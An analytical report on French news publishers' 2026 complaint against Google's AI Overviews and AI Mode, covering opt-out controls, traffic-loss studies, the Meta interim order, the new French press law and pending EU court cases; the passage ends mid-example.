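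Counting impressions also works better for links than for AI answers. If the housing-law answer links to the national daily but also takes a point from the regional paper without linking to it, Google can record an impression for the daily, but the count would miss the use of the regional paper. Publishers would need to know whether Google pays for pages the model uses or only for pages the reader sees.

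Google's commitments do not require it to supply separate figures for AI Overviews or AI Mode. The current list of required data, Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2026), took effect on 31 March, less than four months before the launch. For Search, it requires figures from the "All", "News", "Images" and "Videos" tabs. AI Overviews appear among the ordinary results, so those totals may include their impressions. The list does not mention AI Mode. Google must also explain how its search algorithms lead to the display of protected content, and publishers could use that item to ask about AI answers.

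In June 2026 Google added a report to Search Console, its free service for site owners, that separately shows how often a site appears in AI features (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Site owners can break the figures down by page, country, device and date. At the time of the French launch, however, the report did not isolate clicks from AI summaries. A newspaper could see that it had appeared in 10,000 answers, for example, but not how many readers they had sent. The report also gave no revenue figures, so publishers had very little information with which to price the use of their articles.

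### The opt-out controls

Before June 2026, Google's *AI features and your website* told publishers to manage AI features with their existing controls for ordinary search. They could block Google's crawler, remove pages from the index or restrict snippets, but each of these also limited their appearance in ordinary results. The new setting, called the Search generative AI control, separates AI features from ordinary search for the first time. Google's *Search generative AI control* and its other technical guidance describe the following effects.

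| Control | What it blocks | What the site loses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control | Links and content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, including use for grounding | All traffic and impressions from those features | Ordinary results; AI training |
| nosnippet | Text snippets, video previews and direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode | Snippets and video previews in ordinary results too | The link, and sometimes a still image |
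| max-snippet | Text beyond a chosen number of characters, in snippets and as AI input | Longer snippets in ordinary results | Use of text within the limit, and uses that a licence permits |
| data-nosnippet | Chosen passages in snippets | The chance to attract readers with those passages | The rest of the page |
| noindex | The whole page in Google Search | All of the page's search traffic | Other pages on the site |
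| Google-Extended | Training of the models behind AI features in Search | No place in ordinary results | Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode |

A newspaper therefore needs both the new control and Google-Extended to keep its articles out of the answers and future training. Even then, Google may use the newspaper's pages to help the search engine as a whole understand language.

The new control includes every site in AI features by default, the reverse of Google's default for snippets in 2019. After a site opts out, its content usually disappears from those features within one or two days.

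Google's instructions allow a publisher to make the choice separately for each directory, although PPC Land describes it as all or nothing for a whole domain. A newspaper could exclude its culture section and leave its sports pages in. It could not yet easily choose article by article. Britain requires Google to provide page-level controls by 3 March 2027.

It is also unclear how many French publishers could use the control when AI Overviews arrived. According to Google's instructions at the time, it was still available only to "a subset of website owners". Google opened it to all websites worldwide on 31 August, almost six weeks after the French launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Until then, newspapers outside that subset could keep articles out of AI summaries only by using the older controls, which also put them at a disadvantage in ordinary search.

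Google says opting out does not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search. That is an improvement on the choice publishers first had over Bard, but a site can keep its ranking and still lose traffic. The AI answer still appears above the publisher's ordinary link, and Google warns that it may contain similar material from other sites. If the national daily opts out, the tenant in Lyon can still get an answer about the housing law from competitors' articles. As with snippets in 2019, a publisher that refuses alone does little to stop the service and may send readers to a competitor. News sites could also lose places in Top Stories where Google puts that carousel inside an AI Overview, as NewzDash found in the United States.

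AFP has even less control, because it again depends on its customers' settings. If one customer opts out, Google can still use the same report from another customer's page. AFP would have to get all its customers to agree to opt out to keep a report out of AI summaries altogether.

Google states that a max-snippet limit does not apply where a publisher has separately permitted a use, for example in a licence agreement. If a newspaper signs an updated licence, its tag might therefore no longer limit how much text the model receives. That would depend on the new contract terms, which neither Google nor the publishers have made public.

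## The complaint of August 2026

The Alliance filed and announced its complaint on 11 August, twenty days after AI Overviews and AI Mode reached France. It said it objected to how Google had launched the services, not to the services themselves. Marc Feuillée, president of the Alliance and chief executive of the Figaro group, said publishers wanted a share of the value and payment for the use of their work, and did not want to stop innovation.

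### What the Alliance asked for

In a statement quoted by La Télé, the Alliance asked the Autorité to make Google respect its 2022 commitments. It argued that Google had disregarded them by deploying "new uses of press content" unilaterally, without prior authorisation or dedicated payment.

PPC Land points out that much depends on the word "prior". The Alliance reads the 2019 law as requiring permission before a platform uses press content, so a licence signed after the launch would come too late. "Dedicated" payment presumably means a separate price for AI summaries rather than just an updated licence.

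The Alliance also said that Google had presented publishers with a fait accompli, because it launched the summaries before negotiating and the only alternative to its licence update was an opt-out that reduced their visibility. The sequence of events is fairly easy to check, but it is harder to show that it broke the commitments, which set deadlines for talks that a publisher requests but do not expressly require Google to negotiate before a launch.

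The Alliance said the complaint "in no way" ruled out negotiation. It said publishers were ready to supply AI services with content if they could negotiate the authorisation and if the payment reflected the value their work helped to create. The Alliance had negotiated with Google during an earlier complaint, signing a framework agreement in January 2021 while the Autorité was still investigating.

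Press reports differ on the remedy the Alliance wanted this time. Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard as *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI* (2026), said the Alliance had called for a decision like the one in July that ordered Meta to put forward a payment plan and resume talks. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026), published by The Next Web, gave a similar account. Neither report quotes the Alliance on this point, and the published extracts of its statement mention only the 2022 commitments.

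An interim measure like the Meta order requires serious and immediate harm, whereas the Autorité can fine Google for breaking its commitments without proving that any newspaper lost readers. The comparison with Meta suggests that the Alliance may have requested interim measures, but none of these reports says that it did. mind Media's *AI Overviews en France* (2026) says only that the Autorité can order them at short notice.

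According to mind Media, the publishers' unions accused Google of abusing its dominance as well as breaking its commitments. A source close to the publishers argued that AI Overviews push newspapers' links out of sight, in breach of the commitments. Fabrice Claverie, president of the magazine publishers' union SEPM, said the commitments bar Google from making publishers' content less prominent. SEPM was already in a legal dispute with Google over the neighbouring right and said it was preparing to defend its members. FNPS, the union of the specialist press, thought the Autorité could legitimately open a case without waiting for a complaint.

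### Google's reply

Google said it had reassessed how it pays the press so that payments take proper account of "the display of protected content" in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also told the broadcaster Franceinfo that publishers could choose whether to appear in these features, as Duchêne reported in *Google AI summaries*. Google maintains that the summaries let people ask more complex questions and discover new content.

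Google and the Alliance therefore agree that Google had offered payment and an opt-out, but they dispute whether that was enough. In these remarks Google did not address whether it needed permission before the launch. It used the commitments' term "protected content" for material in AI summaries, which makes it harder to argue that the summaries never contain such content. But it referred only to displaying that content, not to articles that the model uses without showing them.

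By early December 2026, the Autorité had taken no known public step on the complaint, such as an interim order, a hearing or a ruling on the commitments. This is weak evidence about the complaint's chances, because less than four months had passed and the Alliance waited longer for its earlier orders against Google and Meta. At the end of October, a coalition of French publishers announced a separate complaint to the European Commission (Burnod (2026), in *Google AI Overview*).

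### The Arcom estimate

The Alliance cited one estimate of lost traffic, which it attributed to the regulator Arcom. According to La Télé and PPC Land, Arcom estimated that AI summaries had reduced traffic to sites by 33 to 38 per cent in European markets that already had the summaries. Reuters instead reported that the Alliance's own members had already lost that share of their traffic. The first version is far more plausible, because the summaries had been available in France for less than three weeks.

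None of these reports gives the countries, the period or the method, so it is unclear whether Arcom collected its own data or relied on other studies, and whether it looked specifically at news sites.

The reports also do not explain what "traffic" means. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the Le Monde group, whose newspaper belongs to the Alliance, said the figure covered only visits from Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*. He estimated that search engines supply about half of visits to large news sites. On that basis, losing 33 to 38 per cent of search visits would reduce total visits by 17 to 19 per cent. mind Media puts Google Search's share at a little over 20 per cent for news sites internationally, which would make the overall loss closer to 7 or 8 per cent.

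A loss "attributable" to AI summaries is also harder to measure than a loss that came after them. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of media sites worldwide, found that page views from Google Search fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. That figure matches the lower end of Arcom's range, perhaps by coincidence, but it includes losses from every cause. If Arcom relied on similar data, "attributable" would be too strong.

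### Clicks with and without a summary

Three other studies reported by mind Media compare how often people click when Google shows a summary and when it does not. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, observed 900 US users in 2025. Sistrix, a company that tracks search results, examined more than 100 million German keywords. *Le Temps*, a Swiss daily, compared clicks on its own results for the same news searches before and after summaries appeared.

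| Study | What it measured | Without a summary | With a summary | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Searches that led to a click on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% | 47% |
| Sistrix | Clicks on the first ordinary result | 27% | 11% | 59% |
| *Le Temps* | Clicks on its results in news searches | 7.2% | 4.3% | 40% |

The Pew comparison has a weakness, because searches with summaries differ from searches without them. Pew found summaries on 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and on 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a long question might click less often than someone who types the name of a website, even if Google had no AI features.

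An experiment avoids this problem. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one that used a custom Chrome extension and randomly assigned users to ordinary Google Search with AI Overviews or to a version without them. Because assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the summaries.

The experiment had 1,065 participants, all on desktop computers. According to PPC Land, AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 per cent and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements did not change. Users who saw the summaries did not rate their search experience higher. Agarwal and co-author Ananya Sen first posted the paper in April 2026 and revised it in June.

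These results support the Alliance's claim that summaries take visits from websites. They don't directly support a loss of 33 to 38 per cent of all search traffic, although PPC Land treats the figures as consistent. The studies in the table and the experimental effect in Agarwal's abstract measure what happens when a summary appears. Sistrix found summaries on about 20 per cent of German keywords. If searches with and without summaries normally brought the same number of clicks, a 40 per cent fall on one search in five would cut total clicks by only 8 per cent. The loss would be larger for a site that gets most of its visitors from the kinds of question that trigger summaries.

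At *Le Temps*, the click rate fell by 40 per cent on news searches that showed AI summaries, but only about 13.5 per cent of the paper's news searches did. The site's total traffic stayed at around 15 million page views a month, partly because Google's Discover feed sent more readers. Bérengère Farcot, who runs marketing and audience at the paper, said there was no visible effect on advertising revenue either.

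This may offer French publishers only limited reassurance, because nearly half of the audience of *Le Temps* is in France, where Google did not show AI Overviews during most of the period. Farcot also thought that a paper specialising in analysis and investigations was less exposed than a local paper or one with more practical information. Many of the Alliance's members are local papers.

Chartbeat's data suggest that a publisher's size matters too. Between March 2024 and March 2026, small publishers lost 60 per cent of their traffic from Google Search, medium-sized ones 47 per cent and large ones 22 per cent. These figures again include losses from all causes, but they are a reason not to treat *Le Monde* or *Le Figaro* as typical of the whole press.

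Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to Digiday. Google also argues that summaries replace superficial visits and that the remaining clicks come from people more interested in the page.

Reid's objection has some merit against studies that extrapolate from a lower click rate on some searches to a large overall loss. Traffic could also stay stable despite fewer clicks per search if people searched more. The argument about better clicks is weaker. In the experiment, removing the summaries led to extra visits, and PPC Land reports that people engaged with those pages about as much as on other visits. If the lost visits had been superficial, the researchers should have found a difference.

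Publishers cannot easily test Google's account themselves because they have no separate click figures for AI summaries. Digital Content Next, a trade body of large American publishers, asked 19 of its members about all their visits from Google Search. Most were losing visits, but this method cannot separate the effect of the summaries from that of other changes.

### French traffic since the launch

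Early reports from French publishers were less alarming than the complaint. In September, Florent Rimbert, who oversees digital development at the Alliance, said that members had reported no massive impact so far and that the Alliance had no combined figures. Jean-Paul Dietsch of ACPM, which certifies media audiences, saw no collapse in August but thought the month too unusual to draw conclusions from.

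Dreyfus also said *Le Monde* had seen no sudden drop. The paper's apps supplied 36 per cent of the group's traffic in August, and it gained 24,000 subscribers in each of July and August, so it depends less on search than many titles do. Dreyfus supported the Alliance on payment and the transparency of Google's algorithms, while *Le Monde* held direct talks with Google.

Ahrefs, which sells search-analysis software, compared data from 963 websites for the 28 days before the French launch and the following nine days. The median site lost 8.8 per cent of its clicks from Google, and the median site with a .fr address lost 12.3 per cent. On sites where more than a fifth of searches triggered a summary, the median click-through rate fell by 23.1 per cent, according to Fernandez (2026), in *AI Overviews*. The larger fall on heavily exposed sites suggests that the summaries had some effect. But nine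 days at the end of July are a poor guide to a normal year, and the sample was not limited to news sites.

Axeptio, a French company that makes cookie-consent tools, used a longer period. It counted human visitors to 5,372 French sites of all kinds in the three months before 22 July and the three months after, and found an average fall of 7.5 per cent. JDN's *AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Axeptio's head of data, Khaled Ben Zina, saying that the summer holidays alone could not explain this. He pointed to travel sites, which lost 11.5 per cent despite being busy in summer. But many people plan their summer trips before late July, which makes the example less convincing. Axeptio also had no comparison group.

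*Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) compared Similarweb's traffic estimates for seven French news sites and six British ones, which had been exposed to AI summaries for longer. If the French launch had caused a sudden loss, the French sites should have fallen further behind the British ones after July. The estimates showed large falls in both countries between September 2025 and September 2026.

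| Median change, September 2025 to September 2026 | French sites | British sites |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | −22.1% | −26.6% |
| Visits from search | −26.4% | −31.6% |

The French decline began in April, three months before the launch. Google changed its ranking algorithm between 27 March and 8 April, and 239 French websites lost positions while 17 gained. A newspaper comparing this autumn's traffic with last autumn's could easily blame AI summaries for losses that began with the ranking change.

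The comparison with Britain cannot rule out an effect in France. The French sites did worse than the British ones on search visits by seven points in July and ten in August, but did better in September. Smyrnaios considers thirteen sites too few to draw a conclusion from such swings. British sites are also an imperfect control because they were still losing readers to AI summaries.

Smyrnaios then looked at 161 searches that brought readers to three large French news sites. Searches with an AI Overview accounted for 0.3 per cent of the clicks in July and 19 per cent in September. Hardly any of these searches were about news. Summaries appeared for "programme tv" (television listings), "meteo paris", "pain perdu" (French toast) and "amazon". They affected 61.4 per cent of clicks from searches for a brand or service, but only 2.9 per cent of those from searches for information.

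This could still cost newspapers a lot of money. The search "programme tv" alone brought *Le Figaro* 361,000 clicks in September, against 260,000 from its ten largest information searches combined, and pages like TV listings help pay for journalism. But those clicks still reached *Le Figaro*, so they show how much traffic was exposed to summaries, not how much it lost. The sample may also understate how exposed news is, because the searches that triggered summaries were short and popular, while Pew found summaries far more often on long questions.

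No published study has yet isolated how many visits or how much revenue French news sites have lost to AI summaries. Nobody has repeated the randomised experiment with French users, and the before-and-after comparisons cover three months at most. Those months include the summer holidays and an August update to Google's spam filters. Rimbert said the update made the summaries' effect especially hard to measure on sites that host practical information in separate sections.

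## The Meta order, the new French law and the complaint in Brussels

The Alliance had just won an urgent order against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, when it complained about Google in August 2026. The Autorité issued that order on 8 July, along with a matching one for the collecting society DVP. Reuters reported that the Alliance wanted a similar decision against Google, so the Meta case is the best guide to what such a decision might contain.

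### How the talks with Meta failed

Meta and the Alliance signed a framework agreement in December 2021 that covered the period from October 2019 to January 2025. One licence covered the ways Meta's services already used press content. The other covered Facebook News, a separate tab of selected articles, and accounted for about 70 to 80 per cent of the money. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the Alliance's board had accepted fixed sums unrelated to Meta's revenue, and only partial disclosure of how Meta calculated them, to get a high total.

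Meta closed Facebook News in France in December 2023 and then argued that most of the payment should end too. Isabelle de Silva had warned of the same danger with Google's Showcase in 2021.

DVP's agreement expired at the end of 2024 and the Alliance's expired a month later. Neither group's members have received anything from Meta for the period since. DVP complained on 16 July 2025 and the Alliance on 16 September, according to slides by the Autorité de la concurrence (2026).

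Meta based its first offer, in January 2025, on an experiment:

1. For two weeks in late 2024, it showed some French Facebook users plain blue links to news sites instead of links with previews, and measured how much less often they used Facebook.
2. It multiplied that fall by Facebook's French revenue to estimate what the previews were worth.
3. It kept only the part that came from links posted by ordinary users.
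4. It took the Alliance members' share of that amount.
5. It applied a multiplier that it called a "good faith adjustment", and added a premium for titles certified for political and general news.

The real figures are confidential, but invented ones show how quickly the amount shrinks. If use of Facebook fell by 1 per cent and Facebook earned 1 billion dollars a year in France, the previews would be worth 10 million dollars. If ordinary users' posts accounted for 40 per cent of that, or 4 million, and the Alliance's members for half of the 4 million, the talks would start at 2 million.

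Meta's method has some logic, because the law exempts hyperlinks and the experiment isolated what previews add to them. But two weeks is a short time to see whether people lose interest in a service, and Meta did not give the Alliance the data it needed to check the result. Meta's first offer was 70 to 80 per cent below the total under the old agreement, and about half the old price of the licence for existing services alone. Meta later raised its offer to that price, without explaining why a price from 2021 was still appropriate.

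The third step reflected Meta's reading of the law. Meta said that publishers who post their own articles on Facebook, or allow others to share them, agree to its terms of service, which include a free licence. It also said that its other services showed news only as plain hyperlinks. On this view, Meta had to pay only for previews of links that other people posted on Facebook.

The Alliance waited more than nine months for figures on the French revenue of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and then received only ranges. By the Autorité's hearing in April 2026, Meta had still not said how often users saw or clicked on protected content. At a meeting in February 2025, Meta read out the figures behind its offer, but blacked them out in the slides it sent afterwards.

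### The suspected abuses

Meta argued that the relevant market was the online distribution of news, in which it plays a small part. The Autorité instead looked at personal social networks in the European Economic Area, including hybrid services such as TikTok and Snapchat. Facebook and Instagram together had about 65 to 75 per cent of that market's audience between 2022 and 2024, so the Autorité considered Meta likely to be dominant.

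The Autorité then identified two suspected abuses. Meta might have imposed unfair trading conditions by making opaque offers, providing incomplete and late data, and excluding in principle almost all its services from the talks. It might also have circumvented the 2019 law by withholding information that the law is meant to give publishers. Meta called the case an ordinary commercial dispute. The Autorité answered that the disagreement was about how the two sides negotiated as well as the price, and that the law placed specific transparency duties on Meta.

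The Autorité also doubted that general terms of service could replace a negotiated licence. It cited a September 2025 judgment of the Paris Court of Appeal involving X. The Autorité read the judgment as confirming that a platform may breach the 2019 law if it systematically reuses press content relying only on such terms. This reasoning could matter to Google if the company treated a publisher's settings as permission for AI summaries. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper must accept Facebook's terms to publish there, but can use Google's AI opt-out and stay in ordinary search results.

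### Why the harm was serious

The Autorité described the press as a weak industry whose advertising revenue had fallen by an average of 5 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024. The magazine group Prisma Media was cutting one job in three, and AFP planned to save 10 to 12 million euros a year. The Autorité thought that losing Meta's payments in these conditions could contribute to the closure of some titles.

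Meta replied that it had not caused the crisis and that it sent publishers little traffic. The Autorité considered it enough that Meta's conduct worsened the situation and could seriously endanger the complainant's business, even if other causes had also weakened it. It judged the harm immediate because payments had stopped in February 2025 while Meta kept using the content.

The Autorité used Meta's argument about traffic against the company. A newspaper earns money from readers who visit its site. If a platform holds people's attention with the newspaper's articles but sends few readers to that site, the platform keeps the advertising revenue and the newspaper needs payment more. The Autorité pointed to Italy's communications regulator, which bases payment on the platform's advertising revenue minus what the publisher earns from the traffic it receives, so fewer visits mean a higher payment.

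This reasoning could help the Alliance against Google. Google's main defence in 2019 was that it already compensated newspapers by sending them readers, and that compensation shrinks if AI summaries reduce clicks. The Autorité contrasted Meta with search engines on this point, saying that Meta's services are designed to keep users inside them. AI summaries make a search engine slightly more like Meta's services because they give users less reason to leave, although they still link to their sources.

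### What Meta must do

The order requires Meta to:

- negotiate in good faith over all its services that reproduce protected content, with any agreement covering the period since 1 February 2025;
- supply specified data within 15 days of receiving formal notice of the order, and answer further relevant requests within 15 days;
- avoid making the display of members' content worse during the talks;
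- report to the Autorité within four weeks, and then every month until the decision on the merits.

The data include each social network's French revenue for 2024 and 2025 and two years of monthly figures on how often users saw and clicked on members' content. Meta must also supply the same usage figures for all content on its services, so that the Alliance can compare the two sets. The Autorité wanted the Alliance to be able to develop its own method of calculating payment and compare it with Meta's.

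The Alliance asked the Autorité to make Meta keep paying the old annual amount during the talks. The Autorité refused, saying this would prejudge the result and that it could not set the price for the parties, even provisionally. It also refused the Alliance's request for a three-month deadline for a deal, because it had no legal means of forcing the two sides to agree. Publishers received better information and a claim to back payments, but no guaranteed income during the talks.

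The order may also reach Meta AI, Meta's conversational assistant, because it covers every Meta service that reproduces protected content. The Autorité mentioned the assistant in its description of Meta's business and listed the news groups that had agreed to supply it with content, including *Le Monde* in December 2025 and *Le Figaro* in March 2026. It did not examine how Meta AI uses articles or decide whether its answers contain protected content. The deals show that some publishers have sold content for AI answers separately from the neighbouring right.

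### The appeal

Meta appealed against both orders in August, and the Paris Court of Appeal planned a hearing for 17 September (Comte, *Meta appeals French antitrust orders to negotiate neighboring rights*, 2026). The court rejected both appeals on 29 October, concluding that Meta's methods for setting payments "may constitute an abuse of a dominant position" (Reuters, *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators*, 2026). Meta said it was disappointed and was considering its next steps, but would continue to comply and negotiate in good faith.

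The ruling on DVP's order is case number 26/12581. The Cour d'appel de Paris also issued decision 26/12580, which is probably the ruling on the Alliance's order.

Gide (2026), the law firm that represented DVP, summarised the first ruling. The court held that specific rules on the neighbouring right do not prevent the Autorité from applying competition law to the negotiations. It found that Meta's conduct was the direct and certain cause of publishers' inability to assess a fair payment, and that all the injunctions were proportionate. It also ordered Meta to pay DVP 40,000 euros towards its legal costs.

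In 2020, the court confirmed only unfair trading conditions against Google and left open whether circumventing the 2019 law is an abuse in itself. According to Gide, the court again emphasised unfair conditions in the Meta case, but added that Meta's opaque methods were liable to circumvent the law's purpose of rebalancing the negotiations. This gives publishers more support for the circumvention theory than they had before, although the court may have treated circumvention as part of the unfair conditions rather than as a separate abuse.

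### What a similar order would add against Google

The Meta rulings show that the Autorité is still willing to use interim measures for the press and that the court will support it. But the Alliance would find it harder to prove urgency against Google. Meta's payments to the Alliance's members had stopped completely, whereas Google has licences with about 450 French publishers and says it now counts AI summaries in what it pays. The Alliance would have to show that the way Google introduced and priced the summaries caused serious harm, although its own members had reported no massive loss of traffic.

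Google's 2022 commitments already contain much of what the Autorité ordered Meta to do, and go further by providing for arbitration and an independent trustee. Issuing the same order against Google would therefore add little unless the Autorité adapted it to AI, for example by requiring separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode or back payments from 22 July.

The rule on display would be the main exception. Google's commitment covers only harm connected with the negotiations. The order lets Meta improve its services during the talks only if this does not directly or indirectly harm the rightsholders, and it does not require the harm to be linked to the negotiations. It also defines display broadly, to include visibility and referencing. A redesign that reduced traffic to every newspaper would be easier to challenge under the Meta order than under Google's commitment.

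The Meta order protects the display arrangements in force on the day the Autorité adopted it. An order against Google with the same wording would come after the launch of AI Overviews, so it might stop Google from giving the summaries more space but would not remove them. The Autorité would need a different injunction to restore the earlier results page.

The complaint is also limited by how long the Autorité takes to act. If it took as long as it did over the Alliance's complaint against Meta, any order against Google would come in June 2027, shortly before the first term of the commitments ends.

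### The law of November 2026

A new law on the press publishers' right also gave publishers another authority to turn to. The Assemblée nationale received the bill in January 2025, parliament adopted it on 19 November 2026, and the law was published on 27 November.

The law lets the regulator Arcom demand data from platforms and, in certain cases, set the payment. The power to set the payment fills the main gap in the 2019 law. Fines can reach 1 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law also bars platforms from reducing publishers' visibility during negotiations.

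Publishers can rely on the neighbouring right without showing that a platform is dominant, so Arcom offers a more direct route than competition law. This probably matters most with smaller platforms. In June, before parliament had agreed on a final text, the Alliance said it would be able to use the law in its cases against Meta, Microsoft and LinkedIn, according to Journal du Net's *Léa Boccara et Pierre Petillault (Alliance)* (2026). The Alliance had not yet complained about Google's AI summaries.

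Google's commitments already provide for data sharing and arbitration, so the law changes less for Google at first. It may help publishers most after July 2027, because they could still go to Arcom if the Autorité let the commitments lapse.

The maximum fine under the new system is 1 per cent of turnover, a tenth of what the Autorité can impose. On Balanant's figure for Google's 2024 turnover, that would still be more than 3.5 billion dollars, several times the largest fine Google has received in the press cases, so the lower ceiling is unlikely to be the system's main weakness. Arcom will have to work out how much of a platform's indirect revenue comes from news, which the Autorité has never done.

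The law could also affect how the two regulators divide their work. In its order against Meta, the Autorité said it might end the interim measures early if a legal change affected how the neighbouring right operates. It could similarly decide that Arcom is better placed to settle a disagreement over the price of AI summaries. But the court's October ruling makes it difficult for a platform to argue that a specialised regime prevents competition law from applying, and only the Autorité can fine Google for breaking the 2022 commitments.

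Arcom's powers also leave open the central question about AI, which is whether the neighbouring right covers AI uses. A regulator can set a price under that right only for uses it covers. The Alliance also supported a separate AI bill by the senator Laure Darcos, which would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if there were plausible signs that it had. The bill had suffered a setback by June, but the Alliance was counting on parliament to make time for it in the autumn. Such a presumption would have helped the Alliance in 2023, when it suspected that Google had trained Bard on its members' sites.

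A journalists' union criticised the November law on different grounds, arguing that the money does not reach journalists. A larger payment from Google would not by itself fix this, because journalists' share depends on agreements with their employers or on the commission that divides the money.

### The complaint to the European Commission

When the coalition of French publishers announced a complaint to the European Commission at the end of October, the Commission was already investigating Google. In December 2025 it had opened a formal investigation into whether Google abuses its dominance by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting publishers refuse unless they give up their place in Google Search. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

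The French press has very similar concerns. Google's new opt-out, introduced six months after the investigation began, partly addresses the concern about refusal but not the one about payment.

A Commission case is attractive to publishers because one decision could change Google's conduct throughout the European Economic Area. But once the Commission has opened proceedings on a practice, national authorities cannot apply Article 102 to it, under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of EU competition law. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2012 cartel case involving Toshiba that they also cannot apply the equivalent national competition law to the same conduct while those proceedings are open.

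If the Alliance's complaint concerns the same conduct as the Commission's investigation, the Autorité may be unable to pursue it as a new abuse of dominance. That would also rule out an interim order like the one in the Meta case, which requires a suspected abuse. The outcome would depend largely on how the two authorities define the conduct. The Commission is investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI in general, while the Autorité could focus on Google's behaviour in French licensing talks.

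The Commission can also avoid a conflict by leaving a country out of its case. It did this in December 2025, when it opened an investigation into Meta's WhatsApp terms for AI companies and excluded Italy, whose own authority was already considering interim measures.

The 2022 commitments may give the Alliance a way round the problem, because the Autorité can fine Google for breaking them without finding a new abuse. Google might object that such a fine would still apply Article 102, since the commitments ended a case brought partly under that article. The Alliance still has a good practical reason to base its complaint on the commitments, and the publishers who complained in Brussels can pursue the broader question of abuse there.

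## Does the press publishers' right cover AI-generated answers?

No court has yet given a binding answer. The Autorité left the question open in 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what Article 15 of the directive means, was still considering its first case on generative AI in early December 2026. In May the Court ruled on what a country may do to make platforms pay for press content. In November one of its advisers proposed a test for AI answers. Under that test, a newspaper could object to an answer that copies the newspaper's way of telling a story, but not to one that only repeats the news.

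### The Meta judgment of May 2026

The May case, C-797/23, came from Italy, where the communications regulator AGCOM can set what a platform pays when talks fail. Meta asked an Italian court to annul the criteria AGCOM adopted in 2023. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the Italian system was compatible with the directive and with Meta's freedom to conduct a business.

The Court largely accepted the system on 12 May 2026, leaving the Italian court to check the details. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), a state may

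- require platforms to negotiate with publishers over fair payment,
- forbid them to make publishers' content less visible in search results during the talks,
- require them to hand over the data needed to calculate the payment,
- let a regulator set criteria, determine the payment if the two sides disagree, and penalise a platform that withholds data.

The Court reasoned that only the platforms know what press content earns them, so publishers negotiate from a weaker position. The rule on visibility stops a platform from pressuring publishers or hiding what their content is worth. The Court also accepted fines of up to 1 per cent of turnover, the same ceiling as France's law of November 2026.

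The judgment has limits that matter for AI. Any payment must be in return for permission to reproduce a publication or make it available to the public. Publishers must be able to refuse that permission or give it for free, and a platform that does not use their publications owes them nothing. The legal scholar Audrey Lebois explains in *Droit voisin des éditeurs de presse* (Droit de la propriété intellectuelle, 2026) that the Court treated the right as requiring permission in advance and refused to reduce it to a "simple right to compensation".

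That helps the Alliance, which complains that Google launched its AI summaries without prior authorisation. But Google needed authorisation only if the summaries use press publications within the meaning of Article 15, and the Court did not discuss AI.

The Alliance welcomed the judgment the next day as decisive support. It said the Court had confirmed that Article 15 applies to all online service providers "without exception", and that the ruling backed the bill to give Arcom new powers. The ruling did back the bill, but the Alliance overstated what the Court had decided about Article 15. Lebois notes that the Court did not decide whether the right applies to social networks, and thinks its application to generative AI is even less certain.

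Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, returned to the subject on 19 November in a case about Belgium's version of the right. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar thinks the right does not apply when publishers post their own work on a platform, but does when a platform reuses something they have already put online. On that view, Google could not avoid the right just because an article was already on a newspaper's open website. Szpunar added that both sides must remain free not to sign a contract.

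### The Hungarian case against Google

The case on AI, C-250/25, concerns a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including one with free, advertising-funded articles about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

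Like Company sued Google for using the site's articles between June 2023 and May 2024, first in Bard and then in Gemini. It relied on the press publishers' right and did not claim copyright in the articles, so the case is close to the French dispute. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions in April 2025. Two concern whether training a model on press articles falls under the publisher's right to control copying, and whether an exception for text and data mining allows it anyway. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public.

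By the hearing on 10 March 2026, Like Company was also complaining about AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Google had not launched either in the EU during the period of the original claim. But both use grounding, as Gemini does, so a ruling on Gemini would probably apply to much of what they do.

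Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. He advised the Court not to answer the two questions on training, and to hold that an AI answer can infringe the publisher's right in some circumstances. He also thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe the right, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented his opinion as a defeat for Google. The judges had not ruled by early December. Their judgment will bind French courts as well as Hungarian ones on the points it decides.

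### One article and two summaries

An AI answer can involve four separate acts that are easy to confuse: copying pages to train the model, copying them again to ground the answer, showing text close to the original, and stating the same facts in new words. After the March hearing, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz complained that Szpunar had used "training" and "grounding" interchangeably (IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*). The opinion treats them separately.

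Suppose that a regional newspaper publishes a 600-word article, free to read, about the closure of a bridge. A reader asks Google what has happened to the bridge and gets an answer of 60 words. In one version, the model takes them all from the article:

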